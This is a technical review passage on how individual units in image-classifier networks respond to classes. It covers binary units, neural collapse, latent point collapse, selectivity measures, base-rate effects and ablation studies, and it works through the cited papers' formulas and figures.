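If we treat Dalal and colleagues' units as binary, "mountain, bushes" scores 0.87 and "central reservation" only 0.56. Bykov and colleagues' printed formula counts ties as 0, so a binary unit that always fires would score 0 instead of 0.5. This hardly matters for continuous outputs, but binary ones would need a corrected formula.

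Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the 1,000 output units of ImageNet classifiers, each of which stands for a known class. INVERT identified the right class for 73 to 87 per cent of the units, depending on the network, while an older method that relies on outlines of the objects did so for about 19 per cent. Output units are an easier case than feature units, because training forces each output unit to match one label.

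INVERT can also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, and it uses both the ImageNet classes and 473 broader WordNet categories. For feature units, the label with the highest score is usually a single class. Broader labels cover more of the images that activate a unit, but they tend to separate images less well. A label like "animal" may therefore score lower than a narrower one, even for a unit that responds to animals in general, unless labels must cover a minimum share of the images.

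Methods of this kind can only choose labels from a given list. INVERT first labelled one unit "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then made 100 extra images by overlaying random text on ImageNet photographs, half with Chinese characters and half with Latin ones. When they added these images and their labels, the best description of the unit became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The same unit has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", alongside a unit that responds to boxes.

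Watermarks can help a classifier because they are more common in some classes than in others. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, found units that respond to them in a network designed to make such things visible. In place of the usual weighted sum, a B-cos unit with weights w of total length 1 computes

‖x‖ · |cos(x,w)|^B · sign(cos(x,w))

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and cos(x,w) is 1 if the input points in the same direction as the weights. With B = 2, an input with a cosine of 0.5 produces a quarter of the largest possible output instead of half. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond to. For any given image, the whole network also reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, so one can calculate exactly how much each pixel contributed to a unit's output, without cutting the picture up.

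Böhle and colleagues found that unit 341 was responding to text, either in the photograph or laid over it, in all 500 of the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly. These images came from only a fraction of the 1,000 classes and were spread very unevenly among those classes, so the unit's output carries information about the class even though the text is not part of the object.

This unit shows how a description based on class names can go wrong, although it is not binary. A binary version would probably have few positive classes, since few classes are likely to have text in every photograph. A language model given the names of the classes with many watermarks would base its description on what the objects have in common. A minimal image would be more likely to reveal the text, because it keeps whatever makes the unit fire, whether or not it belongs to the object.

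### When silence has a cause

The best evidence that specific features can silence a unit comes from the brains of macaque monkeys. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in two areas of the visual cortex: V1, which responds mainly to edges and fine patterns, and V4, a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. They ran their tests on *digital twins*, artificial networks that predict how individual neurons would respond to a picture.

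For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through its twin, a model that predicts the neuron's responses, and kept the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. A language model wrote detailed captions of these images and used the captions, rather than class names, to summarise what each set had in common. To test the summaries, an image generator made new pictures from them, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to these pictures.

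The table shows how many neurons responded to the new pictures as strongly as to the top 5 per cent of natural images, or as weakly as to the bottom 5 per cent.

| Area and aim | Neurons | Pictures from the description | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppress | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activate | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

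In V4, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked as well as descriptions of what activates it. They worked much worse in V1, perhaps because fine patterns are hard to put into words. The test is lenient because it counts only the best picture for each neuron after a search over rotations, sizes and positions. But the random pictures went through the same search, so the search can't explain the difference.

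Lad and colleagues looked for suppressing features only in neurons that are fairly active for most images, which is why the table has fewer neurons in those rows. A neuron that hardly ever responds is silent for almost every image, so its 15 weakest images needn't have anything in common. Silence is unusual for a neuron that is usually active, so it is more likely to have a specific cause.

The same reasoning applies to binary units, and artificial networks allow a more direct test because a researcher can read a unit's weighted sum as well as its output. An output of 0 shows only that the sum was below zero. Suppose the sum is −0.2 for a blank image and −3 for a photograph of a dog. The unit is silent for both, but something in the photograph lowered the sum. If covering the dog's face brought the sum back to about −0.2, the face would be a negative part in a sense that doesn't depend on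 which state we call firing.

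## Why do units treat whole classes alike?

A unit's output tends to stay steady within a class, partly because the labels push all images of that class in much the same direction during training. Correct classification doesn't require this regularity. A network only has to give "whippet" the highest score for each photograph of a whippet, and it could use a different set of units each time. The shared push doesn't explain why a unit would have only two outputs across all the classes, which researchers have only partly explained.

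### A shared push

For an image of class y, the usual training error is −log p(y), the *cross-entropy*. Its slope with respect to the output of feature unit j is

−(1 − p(y)) · (w(j,y) − m)

where m is the average of the unit's readout weights for the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities that the network gives them. If the slope is negative, raising the unit's output lowers the error.

The photograph affects this slope only through the probabilities. With two classes, m is the weight of the other class, so the direction of the push depends only on the label. In the earlier three-unit example, the first unit has a weight of 2 for "whippet" and −1 for "tabby cat", so every whippet photograph pushes its output up and every cat photograph pushes it down. The slope is −1.2 for a whippet photograph when the network assigns "whippet" a probability of 0.6, and only −0.03 at 0.99.

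With 1,000 classes, m varies from image to image. The direction is still fixed for the classes with the unit's highest and lowest weights, but it can vary for classes with weights near the middle.

Training also changes the readout weights. If a unit's output is positive for an image, gradient descent raises the unit's weight for the correct class. Beagles look like whippets, so a unit that responds to whippets will probably respond to many beagles too, which raises its weight for "beagle". This could explain how a unit comes to group similar classes although the labels don't encode their similarity.

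Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019), in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, recorded such pushes in a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on handwritten digits. They noted the sign of the slope for 30,000 images at 2,350 points during training. In the six units they plotted, the sign never changed for most images. About half of these images always pushed the unit up and the rest always pushed it down, as if the unit were being trained to separate the two groups. The unit's weighted sums for the two groups moved apart during training but still overlapped at the end. The study grouped individual images, so it doesn't show that every digit's images all fell on one side.

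ReLU units can also split a class. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes a network that sorted digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. Its hidden units often came to respond strongly to some digits of a class and weakly to others, although the label pushed their responses to the whole class upward. The proposed explanation is that once the network gets most images right, difficult images that resemble the other class dominate the error and push a unit's weights the wrong way. Digits that activate the unit strongly can counteract this, but those that activate it weakly stop activating it at all. Because an inactive ReLU has a slope of 0, these digits no longer affect its weights.

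This splitting helped accuracy. On artificial data with several clusters in each class, the network reached 96.1 per cent, but when the researchers removed the ReLUs, the units stopped splitting classes and accuracy fell to 80–84 per cent. In a network with five hidden layers, the splitting appeared in the first three layers and in some units of the fourth, so the layer next to the readout seems to treat classes most uniformly. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes a similar finding by Davel and colleagues in ReLU networks. In shallow layers, almost every training image had its own on/off pattern, while in deeper layers most images of a class shared a pattern.

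### Neural collapse

Even when a network classifies all its training images correctly, the cross-entropy is above zero, so training continues to change the network. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase in three network designs on seven image datasets, including ImageNet. They found that the feature vectors of each class draw together around their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. The readout weights line up with these means, and the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector. They call this *neural collapse*.

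The resulting class means form a *regular simplex*, a set of points that are all equally far apart. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

*On the emergence of simplex symmetry in the final and penultimate layers* (2020) gives a reason why differences within a class shrink. If a network is flexible enough to give any image any scores within fixed limits, it can minimise the error by giving all images of a class the same scores. This is because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so replacing each image's scores with the average for its class never raises the average error. The argument doesn't fully cover the features, because different features can produce the same scores. With 4,096 units and 1,000 classes, a feature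 vector can move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score.

Complete collapse would give each unit a single output for each class, but not necessarily only two outputs overall. The table shows three classes at the corners of a triangle, before and after a turn of 10 degrees:

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, turned | Unit 2, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whippet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
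| Goldfish | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.64 | 0.77 |
| School bus | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.34 | −0.94 |

Before the turn, unit 1 has two values and unit 2 has three. Afterwards, both have three. Papyan and colleagues' definition allows any such turn, so it doesn't favour two-valued units, but it doesn't rule them out either. In the seven-unit code described earlier, every unit is binary, yet the four codewords are equally far apart and so form a regular simplex.

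A fully collapsed unit would give the same value for every image in a class, so thresholding it would never split a class. In practice some variation remains, and if the unit's class means are spread over a range, some will lie close enough to the threshold for that variation to split the class. New images probably vary more than the training images on which Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse. This may be why Park and colleagues found less consistent units when they thresholded an ordinary network. If the class means instead took two widely separated values, the threshold could be placed in the gap between them.

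In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) proved a much stricter division for ReLU units under idealised conditions. They assumed a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, with each unit already leaning towards one class. They also assumed that any two images of the same class are positively correlated and any two of different classes negatively correlated. Early in training, each unit's weights turn towards the average image of its class. From some point on, the unit fires for every training image of that class and no others, and the class's features then line up in a single direction.

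Each of these units has one positive class. With 1,000 equally common classes, each would fire for 0.1 per cent of images, far fewer than a typical fc7 unit in AlexNet. The proof therefore doesn't describe units that group many classes. Its assumption about the images also fails for ImageNet, where photographs of different dog breeds can look very similar.

### Latent point collapse

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, come closest to explaining units that are both steady within classes and two-valued across them. They inserted an extra layer before the readout, whose units output their weighted sums without an activation function. If z is the list of these outputs, the training error is

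cross-entropy + γ · ‖z‖²

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared outputs and γ is a positive constant. The second term pulls every output towards zero, while cross-entropy pushes the classes apart.

Suppose the layer has one unit, with readout weights of 5 for "whippet" and −5 for "tabby cat", and γ is 1. For a whippet at z = 0.1, the cross-entropy pushes z away from zero with a strength of 2.7 and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of 0.2, so z grows. At z = 0.5, the network gives "whippet" a probability of over 99 per cent, so the push is only 0.07 while the pull is 1, and z shrinks. The two forces balance at about z = 0.28 for every whippet and at about −0.28 for every tabby cat.

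The same holds for many units and classes. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli argue that the features of a class lie in a thin shell around the origin, whose thickness shrinks in proportion to 1/γ, and gather at one point of it. They call this *latent point collapse*. A shorter argument is that, for a fixed readout, cross-entropy is convex in z and the penalty is strictly convex, so their sum has exactly one minimum for each class. Placing an image at a distance d from that minimum adds at least γd² to its error.

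The experiments used a ResNet-18 with 64 extra units on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 with 128 extra units on CIFAR-100. Training lasted 800 passes through the images. γ started at 0.01 and rose by 5 per cent per pass until it reached a million, after about 378 passes. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Collection and network | Within-class spread | Separation ratio | Robustness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
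| CIFAR-10, extra layer with penalty | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 299 | 0.586 | 94.98% |
| CIFAR-10, extra layer, no penalty | 0.080 | 3.1 | 0.013 | 94.54% |
| CIFAR-10, no extra layer | 0.034 | 1.9 | 0.013 | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100, extra layer with penalty | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 195 | 0.183 | 77.96% |
| CIFAR-100, extra layer, no penalty | 0.136 | 1.5 | 0.007 | 76.79% |
| CIFAR-100, no extra layer | 0.034 | 1.2 | 0.007 | 77.22% |

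The within-class spread is a variance, so its square root is comparable to a distance. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduces that distance by a factor of about 850,000, but much of that is because all the features shrink. The separation ratio avoids this problem by dividing an image's distance from the nearest other class mean by its distance from its own class mean. The penalty raises this ratio about 96-fold, to 299, whereas three other methods for separating classes reach between 3.7 and 11.2. The ratio is an average over images, so a few images could still lie near the wrong class.

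Robustness is the size of the smallest change found that alters the network's answer, divided by the size of the input. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli report a gain of over two orders of magnitude, but their figures show a 45-fold gain on CIFAR-10 and a 26-fold gain on CIFAR-100. Even these may be too high. Their search method, DeepFool, estimates the change needed from the slope of the class scores, so it can overshoot if the scores are almost flat around each image and then change abruptly. Accuracy improves by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

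### Two values per unit

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli noticed that each unit of the extra layer settled near one of two values, equally far above and below zero. Each class's point is therefore a corner of a *hypercube*, the many-dimensional version of a square or cube. For any given unit, several classes share each value, but no class is split between the two. In Wu and colleagues' terms, every class is positive or negative and none is ambiguous.

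To test whether each unit was two-valued, the researchers fitted two bell curves to its outputs over the training images and measured the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. With the penalty, the average distance was 19.8 on CIFAR-10 and 31.8 on CIFAR-100, and no unit had a distance below 11. In the ordinary linear layer, without the penalty, the averages were 2.2 and 1.3. Two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single hump when their peaks are less than 2 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary layer was not two-valued.

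The effect doesn't require a regular simplex. A regular simplex of n classes fits only in a layer with at least n − 1 dimensions (*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, 2026), so 100 classes need at least 99 units. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also trained a layer of 32 units on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and its two values were even further apart, at 44 standard deviations.

They offer an unproven guess about why the points settle at corners. As the penalty squeezes the features towards zero, the classes get harder to keep apart, and training may respond by maximising the distance between them along each unit separately.

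This explanation is incomplete, because the training error doesn't favour distances along single units. Rotating all the feature vectors and readout weights together, as with the triangle, doesn't change the scores or the lengths. The error is therefore the same whether the points are at the corners or rotated so that each unit has many values. Adding the usual penalty on large weights doesn't change this, since rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights.

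The tendency toward corners may instead come from the training algorithm. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so tends to move weights by similar amounts even when their gradients differ in size. This could give a unit's readout weights similar sizes but different signs, and the balance between push and pull would then give the unit's outputs the same pattern. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent, which doesn't adjust step sizes for each weight, would test this explanation.

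### Units limited to 0 and 1

Wu and colleagues' bounded rectifiers and Park and colleagues' HTAF units don't have this gap. Their activation functions push each unit's output separately towards 0 or 1, so the units' combined output is pushed towards a corner of a hypercube. The only thing left to explain is why each unit responds alike to images of the same class.

The shared push can explain much of why units treat whole classes alike. With two classes, a unit's best output for a whippet is 1 if its weight for "whippet" is higher than its weight for "tabby cat", and 0 if it is lower. With more classes, the best output is still 1 for the class with the unit's highest weight and 0 for the class with its lowest. The push can raise a ReLU's output indefinitely because a ReLU has no upper limit, but a bounded unit stops at 1.

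For classes with readout weights near the middle, the push is weak and may change direction from image to image. The steep activation function still moves most outputs to 0 or 1, but different images of the class can end up on different sides. A unit's ambiguous classes should therefore have readout weights near the middle, and comparing those weights with the firing matrix could test this. A bounded rectifier also has a slope of 0 at both ends, so an image on the wrong side can stay there unless other images move the unit's weights.

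This account doesn't require complete neural collapse. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded only whether each unit's output was positive, and classified new images by finding the training images whose patterns in the last hidden layer were most similar. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, this method's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the network's own. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the on/off patterns grouped images by class even in networks whose features still varied more within classes than between them.

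Göring and colleagues also tested whether a network needs this agreement by penalising similar patterns among images of the same class during training. A network trained this way on SVHN still classified 97 per cent of its training images correctly, but only about 40 per cent of new ones. A network can therefore fit its training labels without images of a class sharing a pattern, but it seems to need shared patterns to classify new images. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have changed other properties of the network too.

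Göring and colleagues measured whole patterns rather than single units. Two random images of class c put unit j in different states with probability 2 · P(c,j) · (1 − P(c,j)), where P is the class firing rate. This probability is 0 for a positive or negative class and ½ at a firing rate of 0.5. The average distance between the patterns of a class would therefore show how close its firing rates are to 0 or 1. Göring and colleagues instead report whether an image's nearest neighbours belong to its class, which can be true even if many units are ambiguous.

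## Does such a unit detect its classes, and does the network depend on it?

A unit can separate two large groups of classes perfectly without detecting any single class. Most studies of selective units have used ordinary networks and tested the stricter claim that a unit detects a single class. Several have also switched units off to see whether the network's answers get worse. The answers may not get worse, even if the unit separates classes perfectly, because other units may carry the same information.

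### How many units a class needs

Agrawal and colleagues looked for grandmother units among the 256 filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. They cropped the PASCAL photographs to single objects from 20 classes and recorded each filter's strongest response anywhere in the crop. For each class and filter, they ranked the crops by this response and computed the average precision. Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a filter that came close to detecting the class. For most classes, precision fell sharply even at modest recall.

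They then counted how many filters a classifier needs. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on the top few. Reaching 90 per cent of the full score took 15 filters for "person" and 100 for "cow" and "sofa". After the network was trained further on the PASCAL classes, the range was 10 to 80. These counts are upper limits, because a smaller set of filters chosen another way might reach the same score.

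In the feature layer, fc7, the same procedure needed between 8 and 40 units per class to reach 90 per cent of the full score. Reaching half of the score took far fewer, and a single unit was enough for seven of the 20 classes. After further training on the PASCAL classes, a single unit reached half of the score for 18 of them.

### Measures that disagree

Whether a unit counts as selective depends heavily on the measure. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures on the same AlexNet units, using the 721,536 ImageNet training images that the network classified correctly.

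One measure is precision over the top 60 images, which is the largest share of a unit's 60 strongest responses that come from one class. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, the 2014 paper that introduced minimal images, used a version of this measure with human raters and called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.75. Another is the *class-mean index*,

(μ(c) − μ(rest)) / (μ(c) + μ(rest))

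where μ(c) is the unit's mean output for class c, usually the class with the highest mean, and μ(rest) is its mean output for all other images. The index is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if the unit responds only to images of class c.

Recall at perfect precision is stricter. It is the share of a class's images that produce a stronger response than every image of every other class. Finally, *informedness* is

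recall + specificity − 1

where recall is the share of the class's images above a threshold and specificity is the share of other images below it. Gale and colleagues choose the class and threshold that make this sum largest. Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit whose output has nothing to do with the class.

Of the 2,239 fc7 units that Gale and colleagues examined, 1,487 had a class-mean index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for unit 255 of fc7, which responds to monarch butterflies and has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the monarch photographs did.

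The class-mean index tends to be high because most outputs of a ReLU layer are 0. The mean for the other images is then close to 0, and the ratio approaches 1 even if the unit responds to only a few images of the class. A unit that responds to only one image has an index of 1. A unit can also have a high index for more than one class. The fc7 units averaged 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images it responded to most strongly was "orangutan".

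Precision has the opposite fault, since it ignores every image below the top 60. Unit 1199 of fc6 had monarchs in 59 of its top 60 places, but these were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection. The unit did not respond to 72 of the others.

None of the hidden units separated any class perfectly from the rest. Small recurrent networks, which process a series of inputs and retain information between them, have developed units that do this when trained to remember several words at once. One explanation is that if each word were stored as a pattern spread across many units, the patterns would blend together, and separate units prevent this. An image classifier handles one photograph at a time, so it doesn't face this problem. But the recurrent networks were also much smaller than the image classifier, and Gale and colleagues leave open whether memory or size explains the difference.

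### The monarch butterfly and the base rate

The unit with the highest informedness, number 3290, also responds to monarchs. Its score of 0.91 sounds close to perfect, but monarchs make up only one in 581 of the images. If the unit's threshold catches every monarch, its recall is 1 and its specificity is 0.91, so it fires for 9 per cent of the other images:

| | Monarchs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
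| Unit fires | 1,241 | 64,827 |
| Unit is silent | 0 | 655,468 |

The unit fires 66,068 times, and 98.1 per cent of these firings are false alarms, the highest share possible at an informedness of 0.91. At the same informedness, if the unit caught only 95 per cent of the monarchs, it would fire for 4 per cent of the other images, and 96.1 per cent of its firings would be false alarms. If it caught 91 per cent, it would have no false alarms.

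Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of this unit's firings are false alarms. That can't be right with these counts, because a 99 per cent share would limit informedness to 0.83. Their printed definition of the false-alarm rate doesn't explain the figure, since dividing the false alarms by all the other images would give at most 9 per cent. The error matters little if the true share is close to 98 per cent, but we can't tell that from informedness alone.

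The general formula for the share of firings that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the *base rate*, the share of all images that belong to the class, r is recall, and f is the share of other images that make the unit fire. With r = 1 and f = 0.09, precision is 1.9 per cent at the monarchs' base rate. In a collection where half the images are monarchs, it would be 92 per cent.

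*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and kitchens. Although the training labels named no objects, one unit came to respond to aeroplanes. On ImageNet, a threshold on this unit's activation separated the two aeroplane classes from the rest with a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of aeroplane images detected) and specificity (the share of other images rejected).

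That corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, so the unit clearly distinguishes aeroplanes from other things. But if recall and specificity are both 85.6 per cent and all classes are equally common, only about 1.2 per cent of the unit's firings on ImageNet would come from aeroplanes.

The problem largely disappears for a unit that sorts large groups. If a unit had 400 positive classes and the same error rates as the monarch unit, it would fire for all images of those classes and for 9 per cent of the images of the other 600. The base rate would be 0.4, so precision would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.054), or 88 per cent. Only 12 per cent of its firings would be false alarms, compared with 98 per cent for the monarch unit, although both units would have an informedness of 0.91.

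Ambiguous classes change this only moderately. The earlier unit with 400 positive, 350 negative and 250 ambiguous classes fires for half the images in each ambiguous class. Its informedness for the positive group is 0.79, which is lower than the monarch unit's, but 76 per cent of its firings still come from positive classes.

### A good sorter looks like a bad detector

A unit that perfectly separates one group of classes from the rest scores low on measures designed to find detectors of a single class. The table compares three invented binary units on 1,000 equally common classes. The first fires for every whippet image and nothing else, the second for one in 50 whippet images and nothing else, and the third for every image of 400 classes and none of the other 600. Every figure except mutual information is for the unit's best class.

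| | Every whippet | One whippet in 50 | 400 whole classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean index | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Share of firings from the best class | 100% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Informedness | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information with the class | 0.011 bits | 0.0002 bits | 0.97 bits |

The third unit carries by far the most information about the class but has the lowest class-mean index. The index also doesn't distinguish between the first two units. The table omits precision over the top 60 images because a binary unit gives the same output for every image that makes it fire, so those images can't be ranked by output.

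The units that Wu and colleagues describe have many positive classes, so they would fail any test for a detector of one class. The failure to find grandmother units in AlexNet is therefore not evidence against them. The AlexNet results do give a reason to avoid calling such a unit a "dog detector" or "animal detector" based on a few strong responses, since these can come from a small part of the group. The firing matrix avoids this problem by including every image of every class tested.

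### Switching units off

Researchers usually test whether a network depends on a unit by fixing the unit's output at 0 and rerunning the test images without retraining. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, using a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They counted a whole filter as one unit in the convolutional networks. They compared each unit's class-mean index with the rise in test error after its removal.

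The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was only 0.095 for digits, on a scale from −1 to 1. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Replacing the selectivity index with mutual information gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that explaining networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

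Their measure of damage averages over all classes, which can hide a large loss in a few. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a filter of the last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 per cent for "youth hostel" and 15 per cent for "bedroom". Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 per cent. For more than half of the filters in this layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent for at least one class.

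The worst-affected of 365 classes will always show some loss, even if the removal has no class-specific effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions, which are fixed mixtures of all the filters in a layer. Removing a random direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a single filter did. So single filters carry class-specific information that an arbitrary mixture doesn't.

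Selectivity helped predict this kind of damage, even though it is a poor guide to overall accuracy. A simple statistical model, given a filter's class-mean indices for all the classes, correctly predicted which class would suffer most in 38 per cent of cases. Uniform guessing among 365 classes would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The results of Morcos and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible, because a loss in a handful of classes barely changes the average over hundreds.

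Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network, a layer with 512 units. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent, and at picking the right class out of all 365.

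| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0 per cent, barely better than guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 per cent on average. The researchers ranked the units on training images and tested them on separate ones, so a lucky choice of units can't explain the result. According to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy for "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent.

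The units among the top four for many classes also matched recognisable objects best, whereas units that mattered to one class or none were harder to interpret. For example, a snow unit is useful for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos. In the binary networks too, a unit's meaning, if it has one, usually extends over many classes. The conclusions of *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also allow for some units being important to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

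### The feature layer

All of these losses for single scenes come from convolutional layers with a few hundred filters. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) tested units closer to the ones of interest in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They deleted single units from fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19 and measured the change in cross-entropy on 5,000 ImageNet images, the five from each class that the network handled best.

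Deleting a unit from AlexNet's fc7 raised the error by a median of 0.064 per cent, compared with 0.030 per cent in VGG-19's fc7. Deleting more selective units tended to raise the error slightly less, with a correlation of −0.09 in AlexNet's fc7 and −0.43 in its fc6. The images were the easiest ones, so the error was small to begin with, and these percentages may not hold for harder photographs.

As in the convolutional layers, the average combines opposite effects. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, 597 units were more selective than the median and improved overall performance when deleted. Deleting a unit typically raised the error for its preferred class and lowered the error for the other classes. Kanda and colleagues also deleted many units at once and varied how many of the remaining ones were selective. Networks with a mixture of selective and less selective units were more accurate than those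 with only one kind.

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, found larger effects in a feature layer using a different method. They varied the output of each of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature units between its lowest and highest observed values. An image generator then produced an image to match the altered features, and the ResNet classified it. For four of five dog breeds, some single units changed the probability of the correct breed by more than 0.15 on average. For the fifth, the Border collie, the probability hardly changed.

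The altered unit affects the answer only through the new picture, so this isn't an ablation. The generator may also change other things that usually accompany the feature, such as the head along with the snout. The experiment shows that some units correspond to visible differences that affect the answer, but not that the network would fail without those units.

### Why removing an informative unit can do no harm

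The seven-unit code for whippet, beagle, goldfish and school bus shows that a unit can be informative without being necessary. Unit 5, which fires for the two dogs, supplies one of the two bits needed to identify the class. With the hand-set weights, the correct class scores four points more than every other class when all units have the correct values. If we fix unit 5 at 0, a whippet's lead over the goldfish and the school bus shrinks to two points and its lead over the beagle stays at four, and the classifier still gets every photograph right.

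The removal changes the classifier's answer only when there is another error. If unit 6 also outputs 0 for a photograph of a whippet, "whippet" and "goldfish" are tied. Before the removal, the classifier would have tolerated this error. An ablation test that counts wrong answers therefore measures a unit's importance only for photographs on which the network was already close to a mistake. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* that such tests can easily miss redundant information.

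Training can encourage such redundancy. AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 train with *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network has to learn to classify images without them. When Zhou and colleagues also applied dropout to half the filters of the last convolutional layer, removing any one of them did much less damage. Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout's protection is limited because it encourages a network to make only enough copies of its information to withstand losing the share of units dropped in training.

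The results of Kanda and colleagues fit this explanation. If removing each of the 4,096 units in fc7 on its own had the median effect of 0.064 per cent, the effects would add up to about 260 per cent. Deleting many units together raised the error by more than 1,000 per cent. The comparison is rough, since the mean effect may exceed the median, but it suggests that units matter more together than removing them one at a time implies.

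### Removing a binary unit

None of these studies removed units from a binary feature layer. The effect would be easy to calculate, because only the linear readout follows it. Fixing unit j at 0 changes the lead of class c over class k by

−b(j) · (w(j,c) − w(j,k))

where b(j) is the unit's original output, 0 or 1. Images that left the unit silent aren't affected at all. The answer changes only if some rival gains more than the correct class's lead over it.

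A network will rarely depend heavily on one unit. In Park and colleagues' vision transformer, the largest weight for Bewick's wren was 0.107. Fixing the unit with that weight at 0 would lower the wren's odds by about 10 per cent against a class for which the unit's weight is 0. In the binary AlexNet, about 1,700 units fire for each photograph, so each one probably contributes little to a typical classification too.

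The value a unit is fixed at matters more for a binary unit than for a ReLU, because a binary unit's 0 is as informative as its 1. Fixing the unit at 0 makes its positive classes look like negative ones, and fixing it at 1 does the reverse. Fixing it at its average firing rate would affect both groups more evenly. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing filters in convolutional networks at their average did more damage than fixing them at 0, so results obtained with different values aren't interchangeable.

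The firing matrix allows a sharper test. If the network depends on a unit's division of the classes, fixing the unit at 0 should mainly reduce accuracy on its positive classes, and fixing it at 1 should mainly reduce accuracy on its negative classes. Because units are redundant, the best test would remove groups of units with similar columns in the matrix and compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing random groups of the same size.

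### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens to a finished network that expected the unit to be there. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training error to

cross-entropy − α · (average class-mean index)

where the average runs over the filters in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

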